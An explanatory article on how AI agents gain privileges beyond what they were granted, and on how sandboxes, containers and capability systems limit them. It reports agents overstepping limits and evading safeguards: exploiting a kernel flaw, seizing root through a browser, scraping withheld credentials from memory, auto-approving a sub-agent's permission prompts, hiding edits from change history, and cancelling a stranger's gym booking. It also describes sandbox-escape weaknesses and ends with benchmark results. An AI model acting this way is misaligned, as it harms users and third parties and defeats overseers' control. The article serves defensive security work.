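A software flaw can let a program do something that its permissions forbid. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to become root on one of the company's research machines, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Least privilege cannot remove this source of escalation, because even permissions that are set correctly fail when the component that enforces them is flawed. This is why Anderson wanted a monitor small enough to verify. Least privilege can still reduce the number of privileged programs within the agent's reach and the damage when one of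 them fails. OpenAI still considers it vital but warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust.

In a misconfiguration, the software works as designed but someone has set it up wrongly. A service may be reachable from the wrong network, or a program may run with rights it does not need. Least privilege helps most with misconfigurations because many of them are excessive grants, but a team that adopts the principle can still get a setting wrong.

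Credentials are a third source, because a password or token generally works for whoever presents it. An operator can keep them out of the files and processes that the agent can read, and make them narrow and short-lived, as Silverlock's design does. These measures don't protect against the use of credentials that strangers have left exposed on the internet, which the agents in the Hugging Face incident also used.

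Finally, some services accept a request without checking that the sender is authorized to make it, perhaps because their builders expected requests to come only from their own app. Only the people who run the service can fix this. A user can block an agent from a whole class of actions, such as cancelling bookings, but cannot make the service check that a booking belongs to the customer whose agent is trying to cancel it.

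### Two badly configured environments

Marchand and colleagues cite an early example from OpenAI's *o1 system card* of September 2024, a report on the o1 models' abilities and risks, as a reason for testing whether agents can leave their sandboxes. OpenAI was testing o1-preview, in a version without the released model's safety training, on capture-the-flag challenges. In these exercises, the contestant breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The model was supposed to attack a container elsewhere on the network, but a bug in the testing software had prevented that container from starting.

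When it could not connect, the model scanned the network and found the container-management interface of the host machine that ran the challenges. Administrators use such an interface to start, stop and inspect containers, and a misconfiguration had left this one accessible to the model. The model identified the broken container and briefly tried to diagnose the fault. It then started a new copy of the container, altered so that the flag appeared in the logs.

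OpenAI had given the model a set of hacking tools and a target to attack. The model gained control over containers on the host, which is an administrator's power. The network should have blocked access to the interface that controls the containers, but a misconfiguration had already exposed it. "Vertical escalation through a misconfiguration" is a fair description, even though the model did not have to break any protection. The consequences were small. OpenAI wrote that the security of its evaluation system did not depend on the container or the virtual machine around it, and that the system remained secure.

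OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of troubleshooting it expects from its models. It also saw elements of power seeking, because the model responded to an impossible goal by gathering more resources. The two readings are compatible, because a technician might well take the same steps to revive a stuck container but would normally have permission to use the management interface.

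An agent can reach a flag by an unexpected route without escalating its privileges. According to the same system card, most of the solutions that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini found were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. In one challenge, the organisers expected an advanced Python technique, but a simple one was enough. Such a solution may make the challenge a poor measure of skill, but it stays within the target that the model had permission to attack.

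OpenAI released the finished o1 in December, and its *o1 system card* (2024) reports that the company did not see this reward hacking again on its cybersecurity tasks. That is weak evidence that the model changed, because a model has little reason to look for the interface that manages the target containers if they start properly.

OpenAI found the second case while reviewing how the main model behind the Hugging Face incident had learned its habits in training. An agent had to publish a post on a social media site running on the local machine. The post's "updated" time had to read noon on 22 April 2025, but the site's interface offered no way to set it. The agent explored its surroundings and discovered that its browser was running as root. It used the browser's rights to change the machine's rules on who may act as administrator, gave itself root access, and changed the time on the post.

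When the agent rewrote the rules, this was local, vertical escalation in the ordinary sense of the words. In terms of E, the agent already had root, since whoever configured the environment had put root within reach through a browser that could do anything on the machine. But OpenAI had supplied the browser so that the agent could use a website, and the agent did not have root access in its own right until it used this over-privileged tool to get around the barrier between it and root. Least privilege would have closed this route completely, because a browser running under an ordinary account could not have changed those rules.

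The misconfiguration also affected what the model learned, because the agent received a positive reward for its solution and rewards make a model more likely to repeat the behavior that earned them. OpenAI found that such out-of-scope probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model. A browser with too many rights might spoil a single result in a test, but in training it can help teach a model to search for extra access.

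### Credentials in another program's memory

Anthropic describes a less clear-cut case in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it shared only with selected outside users. Earlier versions of the model, which Anthropic staff were using for their own work, searched for credentials in the low-level information that an operating system keeps about running programs. Several times, they inspected the memory of other programs and obtained credentials for messaging services, source code repositories and Anthropic's API. Anthropic had deliberately withheld these credentials from the model.

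On Linux, a process can often inspect other processes that run under the same account, so the search may have used only privileges that the agent already held, and it was not necessarily escalation. Obtaining a working credential is escalation, because each credential carries rights at some other service, and Anthropic had withheld those rights. Whether the escalation is vertical or horizontal depends on whose credential it was.

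Anthropic had not given the agent the credentials, but they were in memory that it could read. Some attempts to get around restrictions came after the harness had explicitly warned the model not to, but a warning alone cannot block an action. Least privilege could have removed much of this route, either by running the agent under a separate account that cannot inspect other programs or by keeping the credentials off the machine.

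Other incidents in the same system card involved firmer barriers. Earlier versions of the model ran arbitrary code through a tool intended only for editing files, and changed files they had no permission to change. In one of these cases, the model also kept its edits out of the project's change history. On another occasion, the harness stopped the model from starting a second agent with permission checks turned off. The model instead started one with normal checks and wrote a script that automatically pressed the approval key whenever the new agent asked for permission. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege calls for two keys held by different parties, but here one agent controlled both the new agent and its approvals.

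Anthropic's monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's outputs in internal use. At a rate just under that limit, ten million outputs would still include nearly a thousand attempts. The attempts detected were never subtle and often failed. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own. The severe incidents all involved earlier versions, and the company believes that later training greatly improved the final model but did not eliminate the tendency. Anthropic also reports that an outside tester saw a later model, Mythos 5.1, exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. The company rated the incident as low severity.

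The attempts were most common when the model lacked the access its task required, or when an outage or a bug blocked it. The two OpenAI cases began similarly, with a container that would not start and a form with no field for the time. This pattern is consistent with the idea that tight permissions push agents towards workarounds. The sensible response is to give the agent an easy way to report that it is stuck, and to enforce the limit firmly enough that it holds when the agent keeps trying.

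### The gym waitlist

In August 2026, Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported what may be the country's first known autonomous cyber attack. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* retells their story. A man named Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, asked his agent to book him into a popular gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes further ahead than the gym normally allows, by weeks according to Cyber Daily and by months according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026).

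Andrew was also fourth on a waitlist, and he asked the agent whether it could get him a better place. The agent discovered that the system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested this on the person at the top of the list, and the cancellation went through, moving Andrew up to third. When he asked the agent to undo the change, it said it could not put the other person back.

Andrew had let the agent act for him as a customer, so it could make reservations and join waitlists in his name. But it also gained the power to cancel a stranger's booking because, according to The Next Web, the software checked whether customers could make a reservation or join a waitlist, but not whether the booking they cancelled was their own.

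Under MITRE's attack-pattern definition this is escalation, since the agent exploited a weakness to do something that no customer should have been able to do. It is horizontal because the person who lost the place was another customer. Open-Measure's definition fits less well, as "subversion" is a strong word for sending a request that the system accepted. The system's acceptance does not mean that the gym had granted every customer the right to cancel every booking. To say so would confuse E with G, because nobody who runs a waitlist means to let the people on it remove one another. The agent also told Andrew that the check was missing, so it had not taken the gap for a feature.

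"Horizontal escalation through a missing authorisation check" is the most accurate label, and "cyber attack" suggests more effort and hostility than the facts support. The early bookings are harder to classify because Andrew was entitled to book classes, and the agent evaded a limit on dates without taking over anyone else's rights.

ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals-intelligence and cyber security agency, focused on the agent's conduct, noting that it had achieved what the user asked for in an unintended way, that the user had not explicitly approved the action, and that the agent could not reverse it. The gym could have prevented the cancellation by checking that the customer making the request owned the booking. Andrew could not add that check, but he could have limited his agent to tools for making bookings and joining waitlists, or required it to ask him before cancelling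 anything. As with Ana's agent, limiting the tools fails if the agent also has a shell, because it could use the shell and Andrew's login to send its own requests to the booking system.

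## The confused deputy: when a trusted program acts for the agent

The gym's booking software could delete any reservation, because it had to process everybody's cancellations. Andrew's agent could not change the gym's database directly, but it could tell the software which reservation to cancel, and the software would cancel it using its own rights. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) took the idea from an accident some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

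### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler could also write debugging notes to a file the customer chose. Tymshare wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's own directory, where the statistics file was kept. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file entered it as the place for the debugging notes. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

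Every permission check worked as its designers intended. The compiler had the right to write to the billing file and the customer chose the target, but nothing checked whether the customer had the right to overwrite it. A reference monitor of the kind Anderson described looks up the rights of the process making the request, which here was the compiler. In the earlier notation, overwriting the file was outside G, what the customer was granted, but inside E, what the system actually allowed.

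Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in its own directory, but some customers might have legitimate access to files there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler an extra right. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

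Least privilege would have helped only partly. The compiler could write to a whole directory when it needed to write to only one file, so a narrower grant would have protected the billing records. A customer could still have named the statistics file, which the compiler had to be able to write to.

Tymshare's fix let the compiler specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. A request to write the billing file under the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and the system also had rights other than file access. At Hardy's last count, the rule for deciding whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

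### Passing the right together with the name

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares it to a door that has no key and opens for the right people. A Unix program asks for a file by name, and the request succeeds if the program's account has the necessary right. The program cannot specify which right it means to use, so it cannot reserve one for its own records and another for a customer's output.

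A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the debugging file. The customer cannot supply one for the billing records because they never had one. Unix-like systems offer something similar. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a handle to the open file instead of the file's name. The launcher has limited rights, and the compiler cannot reach another file by guessing a handle.

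In Ana's grid of permissions, a column corresponds to an access control list, which records who may use a particular file, and a row corresponds to a list of capabilities. Miller and colleagues argue that the two behave differently once programs start and stop and rights change, even though they look like views of the same information. Access control lists usually refer to user accounts, because an administrator can keep track of those, while a capability system can give every running program its own row. Ana could then start her agent with capabilities for only the billing program's files, instead of everything in her row.

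The main objection to capabilities is that they spread. If holding a capability is enough to use it, a program that receives one can pass it to others, and the owner may no longer know who has access or be able to withdraw it. Miller and colleagues reply that in most capability systems a program can send a capability only to a program that it already has a capability to reach. If Alice's program has none for Bob's, it cannot pass capabilities to Bob's program. Alice can also make access revocable by giving Bob a capability for a small forwarding program, which relays his requests to the file until she switches it off. Switching it off also cuts off anyone Bob has passed his access to.

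This reply depends on the system keeping capabilities separate from ordinary data. If a capability is only a string of characters, anyone who copies the string gets the access it grants. Many access tokens that agents use are such strings, and a model that can read one can also write it into an email. This is a good reason to keep tokens out of the model's reach, as Silverlock and Anthropic do.

Hardy, whose employer had built a capability-based operating system, reported that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones based on access lists. He also warned that adding capabilities to a conventional system could combine the disadvantages of both. Anyone who adds capabilities to an agent running on Linux or Windows faces that problem.

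Even a pure capability system cannot prevent every confused-deputy attack. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved this using a small model programming language. Let V(a, r) be the value left in a protected location r after a program runs alongside attacker code a. The program is free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every a and r, at least one of two conditions holds:

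- V(a, r) = V(b, r) for every other attacker code b, so the attacker has no influence on the result.
- The attacker could have written V(a, r) to r directly, so the attacker did not need a deputy.

Tymshare's compiler fails both conditions. The customer determined what ended up in the billing file and could not have written to it directly.

Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker has to name the target, but not those in which the deputy already holds the right and the attacker influences how it is used. In one of the paper's examples, a trusted program reads a value from a location the attacker can change and copies it to a location protected from the attacker. In another, the attacker controls a true-or-false value that determines which of two numbers the trusted program writes. To rule out such attacks with capabilities alone, programmers would have to ensure that trusted programs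 held no rights over anything an attacker might want to change. Rajani and colleagues accept that this would make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

Their alternative is provenance tracking, which labels each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it and keeps low-trust values out of protected locations. The full version also tracks influence through a program's choices, as in the true-or-false example. It prevents every attack that their definition covers, but it slows programs down. Programmers also have to mark exceptions for legitimate influence, such as a customer's bill depending on what the customer compiled.

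### When the agent is the deputy

Prompt injection puts an agent in the compiler's position. The agent has the user's rights, and a stranger's text influences how it uses them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies.

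David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so that it never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text before it. Training and clear labelling of untrusted text can make an attack less likely to succeed, but he doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem. He therefore advises developers to limit what a successful attack can do, and to avoid language models where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

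*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, recommends capabilities for managing confusable agents. They would help against an attack that redirects an agent to a new target. If an agent has a capability for only one folder, no planted instruction can make it open another. But capabilities would not help with the CV. Its hidden text mentions no file or recipient and only influences the decision, and the system needs the right to approve applications. Rajani and colleagues showed that capabilities cannot stop this kind of attack. Tracking the source of data can help, as it does in CaMeL and FIDES, though those systems completed fewer tasks.

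David C also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent with grant G that has read text from n people with grants G₁ to Gₙ should then hold at most G ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ, the privileges they all share. A stranger who takes control of the agent by email gains nothing, because the agent can do only what the stranger could already do. The rule therefore targets the second of the two conditions above. Applied strictly, it would also prevent an email assistant from filing the stranger's message or adding a meeting to the user's calendar, so most useful assistants would need exceptions.

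The potential damage depends on how much access the deputy has, and companies have been giving agents more. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026, that level of access was routine.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with security agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent. The company gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when it starts work. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and sends the agent carefully worded requests, which lead it to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs record these as the agent's own actions, so they look legitimate.

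In another scenario from the guidance, an agent that installs security patches has permission to change files across the company's computers. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. The agent is allowed to delete the logs, but nobody has checked whether the employee is. Ordinary software could check this before each action, which would be much easier than detecting an instruction planted in hidden text, because the system knows who made the request.

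### When the agent is the requester

An agent can also be in the customer's position, with a more privileged program as its deputy. A sandbox may restrict every process the agent starts, as Codex's does, but programs already running outside it do not inherit those restrictions. For instance, a code editor's extensions run under the user's account and regularly read the project's files, many of which the agent must be able to change to do its job. Sometimes the deputy is on another machine, like the package server that relayed requests for OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident.

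In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe seven weaknesses in four coding agents: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. They found that in almost every case the agent did not have to break the sandbox, because it could write something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe. The researchers work at Pillar Security, which sells software for monitoring this kind of interaction.

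| Product | How the agent's work took effect outside the sandbox | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The editor ran commands from a settings file that the agent could write | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | An extension ran the project's copy of Python, which the agent could replace | Fixed in version 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | An extension acted on version-control settings that the sandbox's file rules missed | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
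| Antigravity | The editor later ran a task that the agent had added to the project's settings | Google accepted the report but downgraded it as hard to exploit |
| Cursor, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI | Docker Desktop, a program for running containers, carried out the agent's requests with its own broader rights | Cursor fixed it, OpenAI classed it as informational, and the Gemini CLI team said its documentation covered the risk |
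| Codex CLI | The harness approved a command by its name without considering its options | Fixed in version 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed anything its rules did not forbid, including system features that could run code outside | Google accepted the report but downgraded it as hard to exploit |

The last two fit the confused-deputy pattern less well. The Codex weakness resembles the problem with Claude Code's rules for forbidding commands. The Antigravity sandbox went against Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start from no access.

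*The hook was already in the workspace* (Cohen, 2026) explains the settings-file weakness in more detail. A hook is a command that software runs automatically at a certain point, such as the end of an agent's turn. Cursor accepted hooks written in the format of another product, Claude Code, and ran them from a file inside the project. The agent could write that file without leaving its sandbox. When its turn ended, Cursor ran the command with the user's rights, without asking for specific approval. Cohen suspects that developers overlook such cases because support for another product's settings seems routine and harmless.

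Unlike Hardy's customer, who supplied a file's name, Cursor's agent supplied a file's contents. Capabilities alone would not solve this, because the editor has a legitimate reason to read the project's settings. Cohen's preferred fix is to run hooks under the same restrictions as the agent's own commands. Cohen and colleagues also recommend recording whether the user, the agent or the original project created each file. This provenance tracking would let an editor trust agent-written settings less than the user's own.

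These weaknesses also show why an agent may be able to do more than its own permissions allow. Suppose k programs outside the sandbox act on what the agent writes, and program i can carry out the set of actions Eᵢ. In the worst case, the agent's reach is E ∪ E₁ ∪ … ∪ Eₖ. A well-designed program adds much less than its full set, because it treats the agent's files as data and does not run them. Lampson's rule for confinement allowed a confined program to call trusted ones, but a program can be trusted because its authors are honest and still run whatever it finds in a project's settings.

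In the published demonstrations of the hook and Docker weaknesses, the researchers told the agent what to do, so the demonstrations are not evidence that agents look for such routes themselves. An attacker could plant similar instructions in a project's documentation. The agent would then be the attacker's confused deputy and would use the editor or Docker as a second deputy.

Sometimes the attacker does not need the agent. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-19592* describes a related flaw in Codex, where the deputy was OpenAI's own software around the model. That software automatically collected version-control information about each project. If an attacker had prepared the project's settings, this could start a program outside the sandbox, with the user's rights and without an approval prompt.

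### Whether this counts as a sandbox escape

A sandbox escape means gaining access from inside a sandbox to something the sandbox was blocking. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them* discusses Pillar's findings under the heading "The escape that isn't one". The agent stays inside the sandbox and follows its rules, and the access comes from another program that runs the agent's files. On this view, the fault lies in that program, and calling the result an escape could lead engineers to strengthen the wrong component.

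Cohen argues that the hook weakness is an escape because Cursor's sandbox is supposed to control which commands run on the user's machine. A command the agent had written ran there without going through that control. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the entry for the hook weakness in the US government's vulnerability database, also warns that the weakness "could allow sandbox escape". The official record for the Python weakness, reproduced in Lutra Security's *Cursor* (2026), has "Sandbox escape" in its title.

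Cohen has the better argument for both of these weaknesses. Users relied on the sandbox to keep the agent's commands from running freely on their machines, and it failed to do so. It makes little difference to the user whether the agent broke out of the sandbox or got another program to act for it.

The Docker weakness is harder to classify, and the vendors disagreed about it. *One Docker socket to rule them all* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that it gave an agent read and write access to the user's entire home folder. Cursor treated it as a high-severity flaw. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but said that Codex's current permissions block connections to services like Docker unless the user explicitly allows them. If the user has allowed that connection, "excessive grant" may be a better description than "escape". But Lisichkin tested Codex with network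 access switched on in general, and a user who switches that on has not really agreed to give the agent the whole home folder.

The Gemini CLI team's reply is less persuasive. Documentation can warn users that a barrier has a gap, but users don't authorize the agent to access everything behind it just by installing the software.

The definition also affects how people test sandboxes. A test that monitored only the agent's own processes would have recorded no escape through Cursor's hooks, even though the agent's command ran with all of the user's rights.

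## Containers and virtual machines, and how often models escape them

With the Docker weakness, the agent didn't have to break out of its own sandbox, because a more privileged program outside acted for it. An agent without such a helper has to get past the restrictions around it. In a container, the kernel enforces nearly all of those restrictions, so a container is only as secure as the kernel and the container's settings.

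### How a container works

On Linux, a container is a group of ordinary processes with restrictions attached. An engine such as Docker has the kernel start a process and sets its restrictions, which any child processes inherit. *What is container security?*, an explainer by the security company SecureLayer7, lists four kinds of restriction: namespaces, control groups, kernel capabilities and system-call filters. Suppose Ana puts her agent and a copy of the billing program in a container on the shared server.

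Namespaces limit what the agent can see. Processes on a server normally share one list of running programs, one tree of files and one set of network connections. With namespaces, the kernel gives the container its own version of each. MITRE lists the file system, the network, process numbers and user accounts among the resources the kernel divides this way. If Ana's agent asks for a list of running programs, it sees its own processes but not Ben's. It can't reach Ben's payroll files either, because no path in its file system leads to them.

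Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and other resources the agent can use. If a faulty test starts to use up the server's memory, the kernel stops it before it affects other employees' programs. The limits also make it a little harder to signal covertly through the load on the machine, as Lampson described.

Kernel capabilities split the powers of root, the administrator's account, into about forty separate rights, such as changing network settings or loading new code into the kernel. They differ from Hardy's capabilities, which each refer to a particular resource. A container engine normally applies least privilege by giving root inside the container only a short list of these rights, so Ana's agent could install software in its container but could not load a driver into the server's kernel. However, a few of the rights are almost as powerful as root itself, and granting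 one of them can undo the rest of the isolation.

A system call is a request from a program to the kernel. Linux has several hundred system calls, and most programs need only a fraction of them. A system-call filter makes the kernel refuse the others. This protects the server from some undiscovered flaws, because a program cannot exploit a flaw in kernel code it cannot reach.

These restrictions are settings, and developers relax them when something doesn't work. A tool that fails inside a container may run once somebody grants another kernel capability or mounts a folder from the host. Docker also has a "privileged" mode that grants all capabilities.

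By default, the kernel treats root inside a Docker container as the same account as root on the server, and only the container's other restrictions limit it. A user namespace maps the container's root to an ordinary account on the server, so a process that escapes has few rights there. According to a comparison by ivision, a technology consultancy, Docker's guidance is to run the program under an ordinary account first and use a user namespace as a fallback, while LXC's guidance reverses that order.

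### Why the shared kernel matters

The kernel stores every process's restrictions in its own memory. If a flaw lets a program change that memory, the program can rewrite its restrictions or make itself root on the whole server. On a machine without containers, this would be an ordinary local privilege escalation, like the one that gave OpenAI's agents root on a research machine. In a container, the same flaw may allow an escape, because the container shares its kernel with everything else on the server. Northflank, a hosting company that sells stronger isolation, warns that an attacker who escapes this way may reach every other workload on the machine.

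Some escalations stay inside the container. If Ana's agent runs under an ordinary account and exploits a badly written program in the container to gain root, it is root only there, and the short list of capabilities and the system-call filter still restrict it. It would need another weakness to reach the server. The filter may also block access to the faulty part of the kernel, in which case the agent can't use that flaw.

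A virtual machine puts a hypervisor between the agent and the host. MITRE explains that operating-system kernels typically have a larger attack surface than hypervisors, so engineers generally consider containers weaker isolation. A hypervisor is also closer than a general-purpose kernel to Anderson's small, testable monitor. According to *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022), a commentary on the payment-card industry's guidance for containers, Microsoft treats Windows containers as a security boundary only if they use hypervisor isolation, not if they share the Windows kernel.

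The evidence that virtual machines are safer than containers is thinner than the wide acceptance of that view suggests. *Measuring the Horizontal Attack Profile of Nabla Containers*, a blog post on container security, describes the debate as almost entirely qualitative, with hypervisors "feeling" safer because programs have fewer ways to interact with them, and proposes a way to measure the difference. A smaller interface is still a good argument for virtual machines because it leaves fewer opportunities for a flaw, but a carefully filtered container could offer fewer than a carelessly configured virtual machine.

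### Putting another kernel in between

gVisor, developed by Google, is one of two common ways to stop an agent from dealing directly with the host's kernel. It is a user-space kernel, meaning a program that does a kernel's job while running as an ordinary process. When the agent tries to open a file, gVisor handles the system call, using a much smaller set of requests to the real kernel. An agent trying to escape through a flaw would generally have to defeat gVisor before it could attack the part of the host's kernel that remains accessible. The extra step slows down programs that make many system calls, and some programs need features that gVisor lacks.

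Small virtual machines, often called microVMs, give the agent its own real Linux kernel. Amazon's Firecracker leaves out most of a traditional virtual machine's simulated hardware so that it can start quickly. Kata Containers runs containers inside small virtual machines and lets developers keep their usual container tools. An agent that exploits the guest kernel, the one inside the virtual machine, becomes root there but must still get past the hypervisor to escape.

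| Arrangement | What handles the agent's system calls | What the agent still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | The host's kernel | The host's kernel, the hardware and any attached folders |
| gVisor | gVisor, with limited help from the host's kernel | A smaller part of the host's kernel, the hardware and any attached folders |
| Firecracker or Kata | The guest kernel | The hypervisor, the simulated devices, the hardware and any attached folders |
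| Separate computer | That computer's kernel | The network and any shared storage |

According to Marchand and colleagues, large companies that run models for others typically use microVMs or gVisor, while much open-source agent software and many tools on developers' own machines use standard Docker containers because they are fast and compatible. Docker containers, the weaker barrier, are therefore common on the machines where people keep their files and passwords. For high-risk workloads, *PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* suggests considering hypervisor isolation or a dedicated sandbox such as gVisor. An agent that reads strangers' emails and writes its own code is a high-risk workload, even if its user trusts the company that made it.

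The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes a similar view of agents in interim advice published on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which models took unsanctioned actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the advice sets out a scale of isolation that runs from an agent with nothing separating it from other work to an agent on dedicated hardware, with an ordinary container in between. The NCSC warns that an agent might find and exploit a configuration mistake or a flaw in the controls, so an organisation following the advice cannot treat a container as guaranteed isolation. It also recommends denying network access by default, which limits what an agent can do if the isolation fails.

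### SharedRoot: a virtual machine with the whole disk attached

The table's last column includes attached folders in every row that has a host, and these folders can matter more than the choice of kernel. On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed a weakness they called SharedRoot in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with the files on a user's computer. When Cowork ran locally on a Mac, it put the agent in a Linux virtual machine, and the user chose which Mac folders to connect.

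*Researchers Walk an AI Agent Out of Its Sandbox* (2026), an account by the security company Secure.com, explains that the agent had only an ordinary account inside the virtual machine and worked behind a system-call filter. A separate service running as root passed in the connected folders. But the virtual machine also had the Mac's entire file system attached, with read and write access, in a place only the virtual machine's root account could see.

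The researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent the agent a short message. The agent used a flaw in the guest kernel to become root inside the virtual machine, and from there it could open the Mac's files. Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI, quoted in *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork*, says the agent read and wrote files far outside the connected folder without any permission prompt. The files it could reach included login keys and credentials for cloud services.

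An agent that becomes root in a virtual machine can reach everything inside it and everything the host shares into it, including anything shared that ordinary accounts cannot see. In SharedRoot, the user had granted one folder, but the host shared the Mac's whole file system. Only the guest kernel's permission checks kept the agent away from the rest, so the agent did not have to defeat the hypervisor. One kernel flaw was enough to expose the host's files, just as it might be in a container.

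Sharing only the connected folders would have made H equal to what the user had granted, so root in the virtual machine would have been a much smaller problem. Secure.com recommends this along with three other changes, any one of which would have stopped the attack: a system-call filter that refuses everything by default, a kernel that does not automatically load unneeded components, and a ban on ordinary programs creating their own user namespaces. A program that creates a user namespace gets root's powers inside it, and some of those powers give it access to kernel code that ordinary programs cannot normally use. But user namespaces also make containers safer, so the ban has a drawback.

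Installing the kernel update would have closed this route too, but another kernel flaw could have reopened it. Secure.com cites a count of kernel privilege escalation advisories that was about 2.3 times the previous year's. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* calls the SharedRoot flaw a "zero-day", but it also reports that the kernel's developers had fixed the flaw in mid-June. A working exploit was public by 17 June, more than a month before the researchers disclosed their attack, so anyone running an older kernel was exposed to a known flaw.

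Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and did not issue a fix. According to Secure.com, the kernel flaw was too recent to qualify under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, and Anthropic regarded the other findings as matters of defence in depth. That classification seems too mild, because a user who connects one folder reasonably expects the others to be out of reach, and the design lacked a second layer of protection around those files.

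Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been running local Cowork sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* describes them as exposed until the issue was addressed, whereas SC Media UK warns that anyone still running Cowork locally remains exposed. The reports probably differ because Anthropic moved Cowork's work to the cloud by default, where this escape route does not appear to exist, but did not repair the local version.

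### A benchmark for container escapes

SharedRoot was a staged demonstration on a single product, so it does not show how often agents escape. SandboxEscapeBench is a set of tests that measures how often a model gets out of a container with a known weakness when someone asks it to. It was developed by researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI. AISI announced it on 23 March 2026.

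Marchand and colleagues put each test container inside a virtual machine and placed a flag for the agent to find in the virtual machine's file system. An agent that submits the flag must have escaped the container, but the virtual machine still separates it from the researchers' real computers. The researchers excluded escapes through the hypervisor, so the results concern containers only.

The benchmark has 18 tasks in three layers. Four involve orchestration, the software that manages containers across many machines. Eight involve the runtime, which starts and configures containers, and six involve the kernel. The researchers planted a documented weakness in every task and used a reference solution to check that the task was solvable. Some weaknesses are simple configuration mistakes, such as a container with too many privileges, and others are old software flaws that developers have since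 fixed.

An expert rated each task from 1 to 5 according to how long it would take a security professional who knew about container escapes. The easiest tasks should take under ten minutes, and the hardest should take one to two hours. Two other experts rated the tasks independently, and no two of the three experts differed by more than two points on any task.

The agent knew that it was in a container and had to escape, but it did not know which weakness was present. Its instructions described it as an ethical security researcher with permission to do anything the challenge required. A high score therefore shows that a model can escape, but not whether it would try to while fixing Ana's billing program.

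Each model attempted each task five times. The first nine models had a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. The researchers later added newer models with a limit of 100 million tokens. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of tasks at each level in brackets.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 (3) | Level 2 (3) | Level 3 (7) | Level 4 (2) | Level 5 (3) | All |
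|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 2.5m | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5m | 47% | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5m | 80% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5m | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5m | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.5m | 93% | 53% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
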